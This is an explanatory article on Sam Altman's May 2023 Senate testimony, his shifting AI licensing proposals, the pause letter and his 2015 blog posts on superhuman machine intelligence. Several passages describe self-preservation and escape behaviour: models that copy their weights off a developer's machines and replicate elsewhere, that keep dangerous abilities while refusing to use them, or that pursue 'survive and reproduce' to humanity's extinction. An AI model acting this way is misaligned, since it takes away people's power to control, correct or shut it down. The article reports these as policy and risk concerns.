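# Sam Altman's May 2023 Senate testimony and the proposed AI licensing agency

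## The hearing and its setting

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the artificial intelligence (AI) company OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the United States Senate and asked Congress to regulate AI. He suggested a federal agency to license the most capable models, as well as safety tests and independent audits. The Express Tribune noted beforehand that this would be his first testimony to Congress. He did not testify there again until May 2025, when Fortune (2025) described the 2023 hearing as the event that had brought him global prominence.

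### OpenAI in the spring of 2023

Altman co-founded OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015, with backing from Elon Musk. Few people outside the field knew the company until November 2022, when it released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that answers typed questions in fluent prose. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of text. In his written statement for the hearing, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) likened such models to a phone's auto-complete function. The model predicts one likely word after another until it has produced an answer. Because the most likely words are not always the true ones, the answer can sound confident and still be wrong, an error that people in the field call a hallucination.

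GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the company's newest and most capable model. Paying subscribers could use it through ChatGPT, and other companies could build products on top of it. OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before release.

OpenAI's unusual structure affected how senators received Altman. A nonprofit fully controlled a for-profit subsidiary. The nonprofit's directors owed their legal duty to its mission of safe and broadly beneficial AI, and most were independent and held no shares. Binding caps limited what investors and employees could earn, and anything above the caps went to the nonprofit. Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment that January, its third, but had no seat on the board. Altman told Senator John Kennedy that he owned no equity in OpenAI.

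All of that is OpenAI's own description. Gary Marcus, another witness, told the senators that the company had become "largely beholden to Microsoft" seven years after promising to work free of financial pressure. The two accounts are more or less compatible, since a nonprofit board can hold legal control of a company that depends on one investor for its money and supercomputers. Altman acknowledged that Microsoft supplied both.

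### What a subcommittee hearing can do

The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law had eleven members. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired it. Josh Hawley of Missouri was the ranking member, or senior Republican.

A hearing collects testimony, but it cannot pass a law, set up an agency or order a company to do anything. Any of those would require a bill that gets through committee, both chambers of Congress and, usually, the president. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said in his opening remarks that the committee had voted unanimously a week earlier for four bills on the abuse of children online, an issue he said had waited almost two decades. But the subcommittee had no AI licensing bill before it.

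Other committees were also taking up AI. Senator Alex Padilla went back and forth that morning between this hearing and a Homeland Security Committee hearing on the government's own use of AI. CNBC (2023) reported that a House subcommittee would take up AI and copyright the next day. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, pointed out that the Judiciary and Commerce committees would have to agree with each other before Congress could pass even a privacy law. Still, Semafor reported that experts and congressional staff thought AI legislation could pass within six months to a year. Durbin was less optimistic, saying that the Senate was designed to slow things down.

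A hearing can put people on the record. Judiciary Committee witnesses testify under oath, and senators can send them written questions afterwards. The answers go into the official volume, along with letters and reports from outside groups. For this hearing, that volume is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), and one outside report takes up more than 1,200 pages of it. Four senators sent questions to Altman, including Thom Tillis, who had not attended the hearing.

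OpenAI's website carries Altman's written testimony under the heading "Submitted: June 22, 2023", five weeks after the hearing. The text must be older, because it places his early May meeting at the White House "earlier this month", its footnotes record visits to web pages on 14 and 15 May, and Silicon Republic's *What you need to know about the Sam Altman hearing* (2023) quoted from it on 17 May. Altman's *Questions for the Record* (2023), his letter answering the senators' written questions, is dated 22 June, and OpenAI's page ends with a link to it. Most likely whoever put up the page gave the testimony the letter's date. Altman wrote the letter with five weeks' hindsight, so it is evidence of what he thought in June rather than of what the senators heard in May.

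### The session

The hearing, "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence", began at 10 a.m. in Room 226 of the Dirksen Senate Office Building and ended at 12:54 p.m. Thirteen senators took part, nine Democrats and four Republicans. Four of them were not on the subcommittee, and Blumenthal took their attendance as a measure of interest in the topic.

Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing audio of what seemed to be his own voice, warning of what happens "when technology outpaces regulation" and listing the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and deepening inequality. He then explained that voice-cloning software had imitated him using recordings of his floor speeches, and that ChatGPT had written the text when he asked it how he would open the hearing. He found the result impressive, but asked what would have happened if someone had used the same tools to make his voice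 endorse Vladimir Putin or Ukraine's surrender.

Several other senators had run their own experiments. Amy Klobuchar's staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and it made up an address to send voters to. Mazie Hirono's staff had generated a speech in her style about abortion law, and she joked that it was good enough to make her wonder why she needed them. Blackburn had asked whether Congress should regulate AI and received four arguments for and four against.

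In his opening statement, Hawley asked whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Durbin spoke next, Lindsey Graham gave up his turn, and the three witnesses took the oath.

Altman spoke first, followed by Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer and the chair of its internal AI ethics board. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, not for the technology itself. Marcus spoke last. He was an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had founded AI companies and was known for criticizing the field's claims. That spring, he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. All three witnesses wanted some form of regulation.

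Each senator then had seven minutes for both questions and answers, and Blumenthal, Hawley and Cory Booker had a shorter second turn at the end. Graham left Altman only one minute to explain how AI might change warfare. Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. Altman's reply to him, a single paragraph in the printed record, is the fullest version of the licensing proposal that he gave aloud.

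### The shadow of social media

Regret over Congress's handling of social media ran through nearly all the questioning. Blumenthal said Congress had a choice when social media appeared and "failed to seize that moment". Durbin said lawmakers had decided to give a young industry breathing space and, through Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, had shielded online platforms from most lawsuits over what users post. He was not sure he liked the outcome, and Altman replied, "Me, either." Graham, a Republican, described a mother who complained to a company three times that her child was being bullied on its app, got no answer, and could not sue after the child's suicide. Chris Coons, a Democrat, said Congress must not act as late on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, as it had on social media.

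The senators' questions came largely from that history, and mostly applied complaints about existing internet companies to a new one. Hawley asked about swaying undecided voters and about software that learns what holds each person's attention. Klobuchar asked about local newspapers, Jon Ossoff about children, Padilla about users who speak languages other than English, and Blackburn about songwriters who had already lived through Napster.

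Altman accepted the lesson of social media but resisted the comparison, telling Klobuchar, "This is not social media." He argued that a person uses ChatGPT alone, can check or discard its output, and can do harm at scale only by posting it somewhere else. He also said that OpenAI did not rely on advertising and was so short of computer chips that it would prefer people to use its products less. When Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever run ads, Altman would not rule it out. Marcus made a different distinction, saying that social media platforms reproduce content while AI systems generate it.

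The comparison gave senators a good reason to act early, but it was less useful for deciding what to do, because the harms they remembered came from products already in wide use, while Altman wanted licenses mainly for models that nobody had built yet. Near the end, he remarked that the session had focused mostly on current risks. He thought that was appropriate, but he asked the senators to make time for what more capable systems would bring.

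The senators' experience with social media companies also explains why the witnesses' willingness to be regulated struck them. Durbin called the hearing historic and said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Silicon Republic contrasted the mood with the grillings of Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Shou Zi Chew of TikTok, and wrote that the lawmakers seemed charmed.

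Asking for regulation was less rare than Durbin's remark made it sound. Montgomery told him that IBM had been asking for AI rules for years. Coons observed at the same hearing that industry had been asking Congress for data privacy rules and that Congress had failed to deliver them. Blumenthal believed this panel was sincere, but he remembered plenty of industries that favored rules in general and opposed every actual rule. It was unusual, though, for the head of a leading company to ask for an agency that could take away his license to operate.

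### Altman's private meetings

Before he testified, Altman had spent a good deal of time with the people who would judge his ideas. In early May he went to the White House with the heads of Microsoft, Google and the AI company Anthropic to meet Vice President Kamala Harris. On the same trip he discussed regulation and China's AI development with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, according to the New York Times article *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda*.

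On the evening before the hearing, Altman was the guest at a closed dinner in the Capitol for about 60 House members, hosted by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Mike Johnson, a Republican. He demonstrated ChatGPT, at one point asking it for a bill to name a post office after Lieu, and took questions for about two hours, though accounts of the length vary. Lieu told CNBC the evening was "fantastic". Representative Anna Eshoo, who co-chaired the AI Caucus, called Altman forthcoming and said there was nothing menacing about him, according to Axios (2023). He was due to brief House members again, including their leaders, after the hearing.

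The dinner attracted most of the press attention, but its guests came from the House, so it cannot explain much of the warmth at the Senate hearing in Room 226. Altman's conversations with individual senators may explain more. Booker said he believed in Altman's values "from our conversations". Blumenthal thanked Altman and Montgomery for meeting privately with the senators. Later, when Altman raised the dangers of more capable systems, Blumenthal replied that he knew from their private talks how deeply Altman cared. Neither senator said when these talks took place or what else they covered. Private meetings before a hearing are ordinary in Washington and no sign of impropriety, but they do mean that some of the questioners had already formed a view of the witness.

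### The terms of the proposal

Under a licensing law, a company must get a government body's approval before it builds or releases a model, and that body can later withdraw the approval. Altman cited air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as fields that already work this way. Under a registration law, a company only has to tell the government that the model exists, perhaps with some details about it, and can go ahead without approval.

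Altman was inconsistent about whether he wanted licensing or registration. In his opening statement he spoke of "licensing and testing requirements", while his written testimony has "licensing or registration requirements". The June letter supports registration, disclosure and licensing. The "or" matters because Congress could have passed only a registration law and regarded his written request as met.

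The licenses would apply to frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. In May 2023 that meant GPT-4 and a few competitors. Altman told Booker that only a small number of companies would ever be able to train such models, because of the resources required. In June he conceded that how to define them precisely was still an open question.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would be more advanced than frontier AI. The term roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but definitions vary. Building AGI safely is OpenAI's stated purpose, yet Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, still called it "a weakly defined term". At the 2023 hearing he would not predict when it would arrive, and Marcus gave 50 years as an example.

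A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as copying itself onto other computers or helping someone make a pathogen. Unlike in an ordinary product test, a higher score indicates a more dangerous model. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had let an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, run a preliminary test of this kind to check whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own.

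In an independent audit, experts who work for neither the company nor the agency check a model against stated standards and say whether it meets them. The Alignment Research Center was independent of OpenAI, but it did not audit GPT-4 in this sense, because American law in 2023 contained no safety standard for such a model.

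## The licensing agency Altman proposed

Altman never set out the whole proposal in one place. He outlined it in one answer to Senator Kennedy and added details when other senators asked. His written testimony contains a milder version. OpenAI published a more ambitious one six days after the hearing, and Altman sent the senators another in June. The versions overlap a good deal, but they differ on points any bill would have to settle, such as which models would need a license and what a company would need permission to do.

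### The answer to Senator Kennedy

Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress do not understand AI, that this might not stop them from regulating it in a harmful way, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology, on purpose or by accident, to kill everyone. Then he asked what they would do if they were king or queen for a day.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Altman would first create a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", hold licensees to safety standards, and revoke licenses if necessary. The safety standards, which he tied to Kennedy's scenario of mass death, would include specific tests that a model must pass before release. He would also require independent audits of whether the model had met the stated thresholds, which he described as percentage scores on particular questions.

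His one example of a test was whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild". A trained model consists of very large files of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. A model that could exfiltrate itself could copy those files off its developer's computers, and one that could replicate itself could get the copies running somewhere else. The example is well chosen for a licensing scheme, because if an agency withdrew such a model's license, the company might no longer be able to switch it off.

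Altman had already discussed audits with Blumenthal, who asked about independent labs that would give AI systems scorecards or something like the nutrition labels on food. Altman liked the idea and said that companies should publish their own test results, including weaknesses, and that independent agencies or companies should publish theirs. Those audits would inform users, while the ones he described to Kennedy would help decide whether a product could go on sale. He did not say whether the same auditors would do both. He also told the senators that OpenAI already brought in outside experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits" before a release. In the corresponding sentence of his written testimony, the experts provide only "feedback", which better describes the preliminary test that the Alignment Research Center ran on GPT-4.

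### Where the agency came from

Marcus was the first witness to call for a new AI agency, though press accounts credited Altman with the idea. Marcus told Durbin that the risks were so numerous, and the field so hard to keep up with, that the United States probably needed a Cabinet-level organization for AI. Altman suggested licensing and testing requirements in his opening statement without saying who would run them, and he did not mention a new agency in the policy part of his written testimony. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) nevertheless reported that he had proposed "a U.S. or global agency" to license the most powerful systems.

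Graham then put the idea to Altman, pointing out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He asked whether the tools Altman was creating should need a license too. Altman said yes and added, "We've been calling for this." When Graham asked whether an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress" would be the best way to do it, Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic. He put a new agency at the top of his list for Kennedy only after that exchange. On the record, at least, Altman brought the idea of licensing, then agreed to the agency and adopted it as his own proposal. The agency may have come up earlier in his private talks with the senators.

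Graham also asked whether companies would have more incentive to behave "if you could actually be taken out of business", and Altman answered that an agency should clearly be able to revoke a license, the harshest sanction in the proposal. Neither man mentioned a milder sanction, such as a fine or an order to fix a fault. If the agency could only close a large company down or leave it alone, it would probably leave it alone most of the time.

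### Which models would need a license

Graham had asked about the tools OpenAI was building at the time, so Altman's yes could have covered ChatGPT. His answer to Hirono was narrower. She said she could not imagine a licensing scheme for so vast a technology, and asked whether he had in mind something like the Federal Trade Commission or the Federal Communications Commission. Altman first said he liked the idea of labeling AI-generated images. She replied that nobody needed a licensing scheme for that, and he agreed. He said licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to AGI, which might take a long time.

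Under that limit, the systems behind the fake election tweets, cloned voices and imitation Garth Brooks songs would not need a license.

Ossoff observed that any law would have to define what it regulates, and asked Altman to attempt a definition. Altman said the easiest way would be a compute threshold, a cutoff at some amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic a computer performs. The threshold would have to change over time, for instance falling as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

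Altman preferred a capability threshold, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. A model that could do certain listed things would fall under the licensing regime, and he left the list to the senators. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he asked to follow up in writing, but then named a model that can "persuade, manipulate, influence a person's behavior or a person's beliefs" and one that could help create novel biological agents.

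The persuasion example is hard to reconcile with what Altman had told Hirono. Earlier that morning he had said that models' ability to manipulate and persuade people was among his greatest concerns, with an election a year away, and Marcus had cited an unpublished paper reporting that opinionated language models change their users' views. A persuasion threshold might therefore have covered models already on the market. Altman was answering off the cuff after asking not to, so it would be unfair to make too much of his wording. Still, a drafter who took the example literally could have written a law that required a license for GPT-4, which he had just said he did not want.

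Ossoff then asked whether the law should forbid a capability itself or only its use. Altman wanted limits on both what a released model can do and what it actually does. He called this defense in depth, a security term for using several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster. Under his proposal, the ability to help design a pathogen would mean a model needed a license, but it might also be a reason to refuse one. He never said which capabilities would only bring scrutiny and which would rule a model out.

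Below the line, startups, researchers and open-source developers would work under lighter rules.

### The milder written version

In his written testimony, Altman asked the government to "consider" combining licensing or registration requirements for models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities" with incentives for full compliance. He did not name the incentives, which could be penalties or rewards such as easier access to government contracts.

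Companies would have to test their models internally and externally before release and publish the results. Altman asked the government to facilitate "multi-stakeholder processes" for writing the safety requirements, rather than asking a licensing body to write them. A broad range of experts and organizations would draw up and keep updating the standards, tests, disclosure rules and arrangements for outside checks. His reason was that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules.

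This differs from the answer to Kennedy in substance as well as tone. An agency that writes its own tests can impose them over the industry's objections, whereas a multi-stakeholder process usually requires some agreement, and the companies that build the models will know more about them than the other participants. But Blumenthal warned at the hearing that companies would "run circles around" any agency that lacked scientific expertise, and a multi-stakeholder process could provide some. Outsiders could draft the standards and an agency could enforce them, though Altman did not spell out such an arrangement.

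### The international part

Durbin hoped for a great American agency but worried that it could do nothing about AI from abroad. Altman replied that the United States should lead and act first, and that the world would still need something global. He conceded that this sounded naive. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, as a precedent. The IAEA dates from 1957. It grew out of "deep fears and expectations" about nuclear technology, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*.

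He argued that it was feasible because training a leading model takes large numbers of specialized chips, competitive chips are scarce, and the US has power over the companies involved. He thought the US could use that power to set standards that other countries would need to join. When Graham raised China, Altman said that a world organization was not strictly necessary, as long as some set of controls had global effect.

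Graham's nuclear comparison was to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses individual American plants. Altman's was to the IAEA, which does not license plants but sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. By analogy, an American agency would issue the AI licenses and an international body would check for violations.

On 22 May Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever took the comparison further in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. They thought AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the day. Quartz presented the post as a continuation of Altman's testimony to Congress.

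The international authority that OpenAI's founders proposed would cover any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, restrict how widely they released their systems, and set security requirements. Tracking computing power and energy use would make the scheme easier to carry out. The founders also suggested limiting the speed of AI development, which Altman had not mentioned to the senators and which would be a much bigger intervention than licensing. Leading developers could agree, with the authority's backing, to cap the yearly growth of capability at the frontier, or major governments could set up a joint project and bring many of the existing efforts into it.

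In other respects, the founders asked for less than Altman had at the hearing. Companies would first adopt some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries would follow. The authority would deal only with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and leave each country to decide matters such as what an AI may say. The founders thought existing systems posed risks in line with those of other internet technologies, and that society's likely responses were appropriate. The comparison was odd, since speakers at the hearing six days earlier had repeatedly expressed regret about social media.

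They also wanted the public to decide democratically on the limits for the most powerful systems, but admitted they did not know how to arrange this.

### The June letter

Kennedy and Durbin both asked in writing what Congress should do, and Altman sent them the same passage in his replies on 22 June. He supported registration, disclosure and licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models". Foundation models are general-purpose models that developers adapt to many products, and he meant the ones likely to prove more capable than models already shown to be safe.

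That was a new threshold. He had talked to Hirono about licenses for models approaching AGI, and the May post was about systems well beyond AGI. The June threshold might have covered the next model a leading company trained. It would also rise without new legislation as developers showed stronger models to be safe. It is arguably the best definition he gave, though it depends on someone deciding whether a given model is safe, and he did not say who.

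Altman wrote that disclosure would let policymakers see what was happening at the frontier and design better rules, as long as the government kept the information secure. A license could require companies to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art security and safeguards. Altman did not mention the new agency, the power to revoke a license, or the independent audits in this passage. He wrote that companies could make voluntary commitments in the meantime, for example on testing before release.

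At the hearing, Altman had promised Kennedy's office a long list of tests. Kennedy now asked for the dangerous capability evaluations that OpenAI used and, separately, for a specific list of tests that a model had to pass before deployment. Altman answered the first request by enclosing the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI's published report on that model's risks, and giving the relevant page numbers. He answered the second by describing a process.

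Altman said OpenAI sometimes set numerical targets, such as the percentage of outputs in a risk category that a model should refuse to produce. At other times it relied on judgment, such as whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a reasonably stable point. By his own account, then, even OpenAI did not have the fixed set of pass-or-fail tests at the center of his answer to Kennedy, so Congress could not have copied them from the company into law. This does not make the proposal insincere, since one purpose of an agency would be to get such tests written, and Altman expected the standards to develop alongside public policy.

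The process looks a lot like a small version of his licensing scheme. Models went to a safety board for heightened review if they were likely to have much greater or more novel capabilities than their predecessors, often because OpenAI had trained them with much more computation, while models comparable to those already in use did not need this review. Altman was more or less proposing that the government do for the industry what this board did for OpenAI, except that companies could not overrule the government.

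Durbin had also asked about liability. Altman wanted AI providers, the companies that build on their services, and users to share responsibility according to what each controls. He argued that rules that were too strict would lead companies to restrict useful features, while overly lax ones would let them profit at society's expense. He did not address whether a license would give a company any protection in court.

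### One model's path through the scheme

To see the gaps, suppose a company already sells a model about as capable as GPT-4 and plans to train a successor with ten times the computation.

The company first needs to know whether the rules apply to it. It could check a compute threshold before it starts training, because it has to plan its computation in advance, but it could only forecast whether it would cross a capability threshold, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The June phrase "likely to prove more capable" seems to allow for such a forecast. Altman also left open who would set the threshold. He told Ossoff that the list of capabilities was up to the senators. The multi-stakeholder process in his written testimony was meant to set standards for models already subject to a license or registration, so somebody else would have to decide which models those were.

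Altman's statements conflict on whether a company would need approval before training a model. In both his spoken and his written testimony, he referred to requirements for "development and release". He told Hawley that the important thing was standards a model has to pass "before training", and when Senator Peter Welch compared building an AI system without a license to building a nuclear reactor without one, he called it a great analogy. But the tests he described to Kennedy and the risk assessments in the June letter come later, before deployment. If approval were required only at release, our imaginary company could train the model and use it internally without asking anyone. A model that can copy itself onto other computers is dangerous before any customer sees it. Altman seemed aware of this, since he told Hawley that OpenAI might one day worry about creating something dangerous during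 training.

If the agency has to approve the training run, it will not yet have a model to examine. It could look at the company's security, its testing plans and the record of its previous model, but Altman did not say what it should consider. It is also unclear what would be licensed. He talked to Kennedy about licensing an "effort" and to Ossoff about licensing "systems", while Graham's threat to put a firm out of business suggests a license for the whole company. With a company license, a firm might not have to apply again for each new model, as it would with a model license.

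After the agency approved and the company finished training, the company and outsiders would each run dangerous capability evaluations, and auditors would come in. Altman wanted the auditors to be independent of both the company and the agency, but he did not say who would choose them, pay them or certify that they were competent. Auditors picked and paid by the company would have a reason to please it. If the agency picked them, they would be less independent of it than he wanted. The outside test of GPT-4 is not much help as a precedent, because OpenAI arranged it.

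If a model failed by copying itself to another server in a test environment, the company might retrain it, add safeguards, release it only to a few trusted customers, lock it away or delete it. Altman did not tell the senators which of these the agency could order. Safeguards are especially hard to judge because a model that refuses to do something may still be able to do it. According to Altman's written testimony, GPT-4 refused more than 99 percent of requests for disallowed content. But he told Ossoff that he wanted limits on ability as well as behavior, which suggests that a model with dangerous abilities should fail even if it refuses to use them. The May post comes closest to giving a rule for such cases, since it would let the international authority restrict the degree of deployment without banning it outright.

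Altman did not say whether a model that had passed its tests would need a new license if someone later added to its abilities, or who would have to apply for it. For example, after the model went on sale, another firm might give it access to the internet and a way to write and run code. It could then do things that nobody had tested. Marcus told the senators that something like this had already happened. OpenAI had added plugins to ChatGPT a month after releasing GPT-4, and outside developers had soon built Auto-GPT, a program with internet access and greater powers of automation.

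Finally, the agency may decide that the model is too dangerous and revoke the license. This would take effect quickly for a model like GPT-4, because OpenAI shared the weights only with Microsoft and let everyone else use the model through its own services, which it could turn off. If our company had published the weights, nobody could recall the copies. Altman did not say what evidence the agency would need, whether the company could appeal, or what would happen to other businesses whose products ran on the model.

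### Why he preferred standards to a pause

A more drastic idea was already circulating when Altman testified. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had published the open letter that Marcus signed. *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments* called for the six-month pause in training to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. It also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

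The signatories cited OpenAI in support. It had recently written that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and that the most advanced projects might need to agree to limit the growth of their computation. The signatories agreed and said that point had come.

At the hearing, Hawley described the letter as a call for a moratorium on any further AI development. Marcus corrected him, as the organizers had corrected others in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The letter had not called for a halt to AI research in general or to the use of products already on the market.

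Altman had first responded in April, at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him as saying. An earlier version had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, which he denied. He also complained, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, that the signatories had ignored the safety issues in what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. (That is a fair criticism of the letter. It applies equally to a license that covers only the underlying model.)

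Altman told Hawley that the letter's frame was wrong, because the important things were audits, safety standards and red teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. He was not sure what anyone would do after a six-month pause, or whether they would then pause for another six. OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 to release it, and he wanted to build on the standards it had used then. He expected that OpenAI would someday find something it did not understand and need to stop, but he saw no reason yet to hold off training the next model.

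There is a good argument in this, because a standard holds back a dangerous model for as long as it stays dangerous, whereas a six-month pause ends regardless of what anyone has learned. But the signatories wanted the labs and independent experts to use those six months to develop shared safety rules. These were the standards Altman preferred to a pause, and he told Kennedy in June that they were still under development. Choosing standards over a pause therefore meant having neither until someone wrote them.

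Altman told Hawley that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. On that timetable OpenAI would have lost very little by accepting the pause, so fear of a setback does not seem to explain his position. He was not against slowing down in principle either, since in a post six days later he proposed a limit on how much AI capability could grow each year. In the same post, OpenAI's founders argued that stopping superintelligence altogether would be risky and difficult, because the benefits were so large, the cost of building it was falling and more and more groups were trying to build it. They said that stopping them all would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway. They may well be right, but the letter's signatories had asked only for a six-month pause.

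At the end of May, Altman signed a different statement, a single 22-word sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) remarked that it was hardly more nuanced than the letter he had criticized for lacking nuance. The statement did not commit him to a pause or any other particular measure.

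Almost no one at the hearing defended the pause. Blumenthal said the world would not wait, Booker said that nobody was pausing, and Montgomery doubted that it was practical. Marcus agreed with Booker that it was unrealistic and said he had signed the letter to draw attention to the problem. He wanted to delay release to something like 100 million people until the developer had made a good safety case, which is a documented argument, open to outside review, that a system is safe enough for its stated use. This is close to the pre-release approval that Altman had described to Kennedy. But Marcus would have kept new products off the mass market until their safety cases were ready, while Altman was willing to keep releasing them under OpenAI's own standards in the meantime.

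## How a warning about extinction was taken as a warning about jobs

Altman's case for licenses depended on what future models might do. In 2015 he had written that they might kill everyone. Blumenthal read that warning to him early in the questioning, and the conversation that followed was mostly about jobs.

### The exchange

Blumenthal had said in his opening statement that his biggest nightmare was a "looming new industrial revolution" that would displace millions of workers. In his second question to Altman, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he read a sentence in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then said, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and repeated that this was his biggest nightmare. He asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether Altman shared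 his concern.

Altman answered only the question about jobs. He expected a significant impact but thought its form would be very hard to predict, as in earlier technological revolutions. He said GPT-4 would automate some jobs away entirely and create others that he believed would be much better. He also said that people should think of it as "a tool, not a creature", and that it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs. In his view, softening the effects would take some partnership with industry but mostly action by government. He finished by saying he was optimistic about the jobs of the future.

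He did not say whether Blumenthal had understood the sentence correctly.

Blumenthal then asked the other two witnesses for their reactions. Montgomery began with "On the jobs point" and kept to that subject. She said that her own job had not existed when she joined IBM and that the company had pledged to train 30 million people by 2030.

Marcus disagreed with Altman about jobs. He said past technologies had always brought new professions, but he expected AGI to eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs, though he did not know whether that would take ten years or a hundred. He then said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear. Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is", he said, and he thought it was relevant to find out.

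Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman again began with jobs, then said his worst fears were that "we, the field, the technology, the industry cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways and was why he and his colleagues had started the company. "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he said. He wanted to be vocal about that and to work with the government to prevent it.

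Altman wanted to be vocal, but he was not very specific. The best clue to his meaning is his remark about why OpenAI exists, because he co-founded it in the same year that he wrote the sentence Blumenthal had quoted. A listener would have had to know that already to understand the clue. Blumenthal thanked him, said he hoped the rest of the industry would follow the example of OpenAI and IBM, and gave way to Hawley, who opened with pleasantries about Missouri. Nobody asked what "quite wrong" meant, including Durbin, who repeated the phrase a little later as an example of language that was hard to forget.

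### The posts behind the quotation

Blumenthal quoted the sentence accurately. It opens the argument of *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which Altman posted on his personal blog in early 2015. OpenAI did not exist yet, and Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises startups. He used "superhuman machine intelligence" to mean AI more capable than humans.

The next sentence shows that he meant human extinction. He thought some other dangers, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human being, whereas superhuman machine intelligence could.

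Altman thought a machine could wipe people out without being evil. He thought it more likely that the machine would not care about people and would wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, since most goals could use resources that people are using. He compared this to washing our hands without any ill will toward the bacteria.

He also explained where a dangerous goal might come from. Developers usually give a learning program a "fitness function", a measure of success that it optimizes. Altman thought someone would probably try "survive and reproduce" as one eventually. Even if nobody did, surviving and reproducing would help a program achieve many other goals. He had learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted.

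Altman was not sure humanity could survive machine intelligence. One of his favorite explanations for the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilizations, was that biological intelligence always ends up creating machines that wipe it out.

Much of the rest of the post is about timing. Altman wrote that self-improving software might improve exponentially, so progress could look slow and then suddenly "go vertical", though it might also be too gradual to notice. Human intelligence might turn out to come from a small number of algorithms running on a lot of computing power. In that case, researchers could be one algorithm away or completely off track. He found it hard to hold a strong opinion on whether the machines were ten years away or a hundred. He objected to the common view that they would be very dangerous but were far off or would never arrive, calling it "sloppy,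 dangerous thinking".

Altman's second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, came out in the week of 6 March, according to Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015). In it, he called on the US government and all other governments to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. He generally thought that governments over-regulated technology, but he was willing to make an exception when humanity's survival was in question. He warned that malicious people might use machine intelligence to wreak havoc on financial markets or air traffic control, or that somebody might build a superhuman machine that then acted unpredictably.

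Altman first wanted regulators to look around the world for groups that were training such a machine or getting significant help from one. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to disclose how they did it.

Past a certain checkpoint, developers would also have to take precautions, such as working only on computers with no network connection, getting human approval for each round of a program's self-improvement, or letting outsiders review parts of the code. Altman doubted that this would prevent anything except accidental errors, because people would always be the weak link.

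His most ambitious demand was that the first superhuman machine have built-in rules. It would have to do no harm to humanity, detect other such machines without acting against them, and otherwise have no effect on the world. He admitted that nobody knew how to do any of this, and he wanted research to start immediately, with plenty of government funding for groups that followed the rules. In the longer term he wanted a framework for coexisting with such machines, and the most optimistic version he could think of was some kind of merger between them and humans.

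Neither post mentions jobs. Altman's mention of havoc in financial markets is about as close as he came to economics, and he meant it as an example of sabotage. His objection that a deadly virus would leave some people alive makes sense only if he was thinking of extinction rather than unemployment. The press understood this at the time. VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator’s Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation* explained that the second post was about machines that could get smarter on their own and outdo people in many ways.

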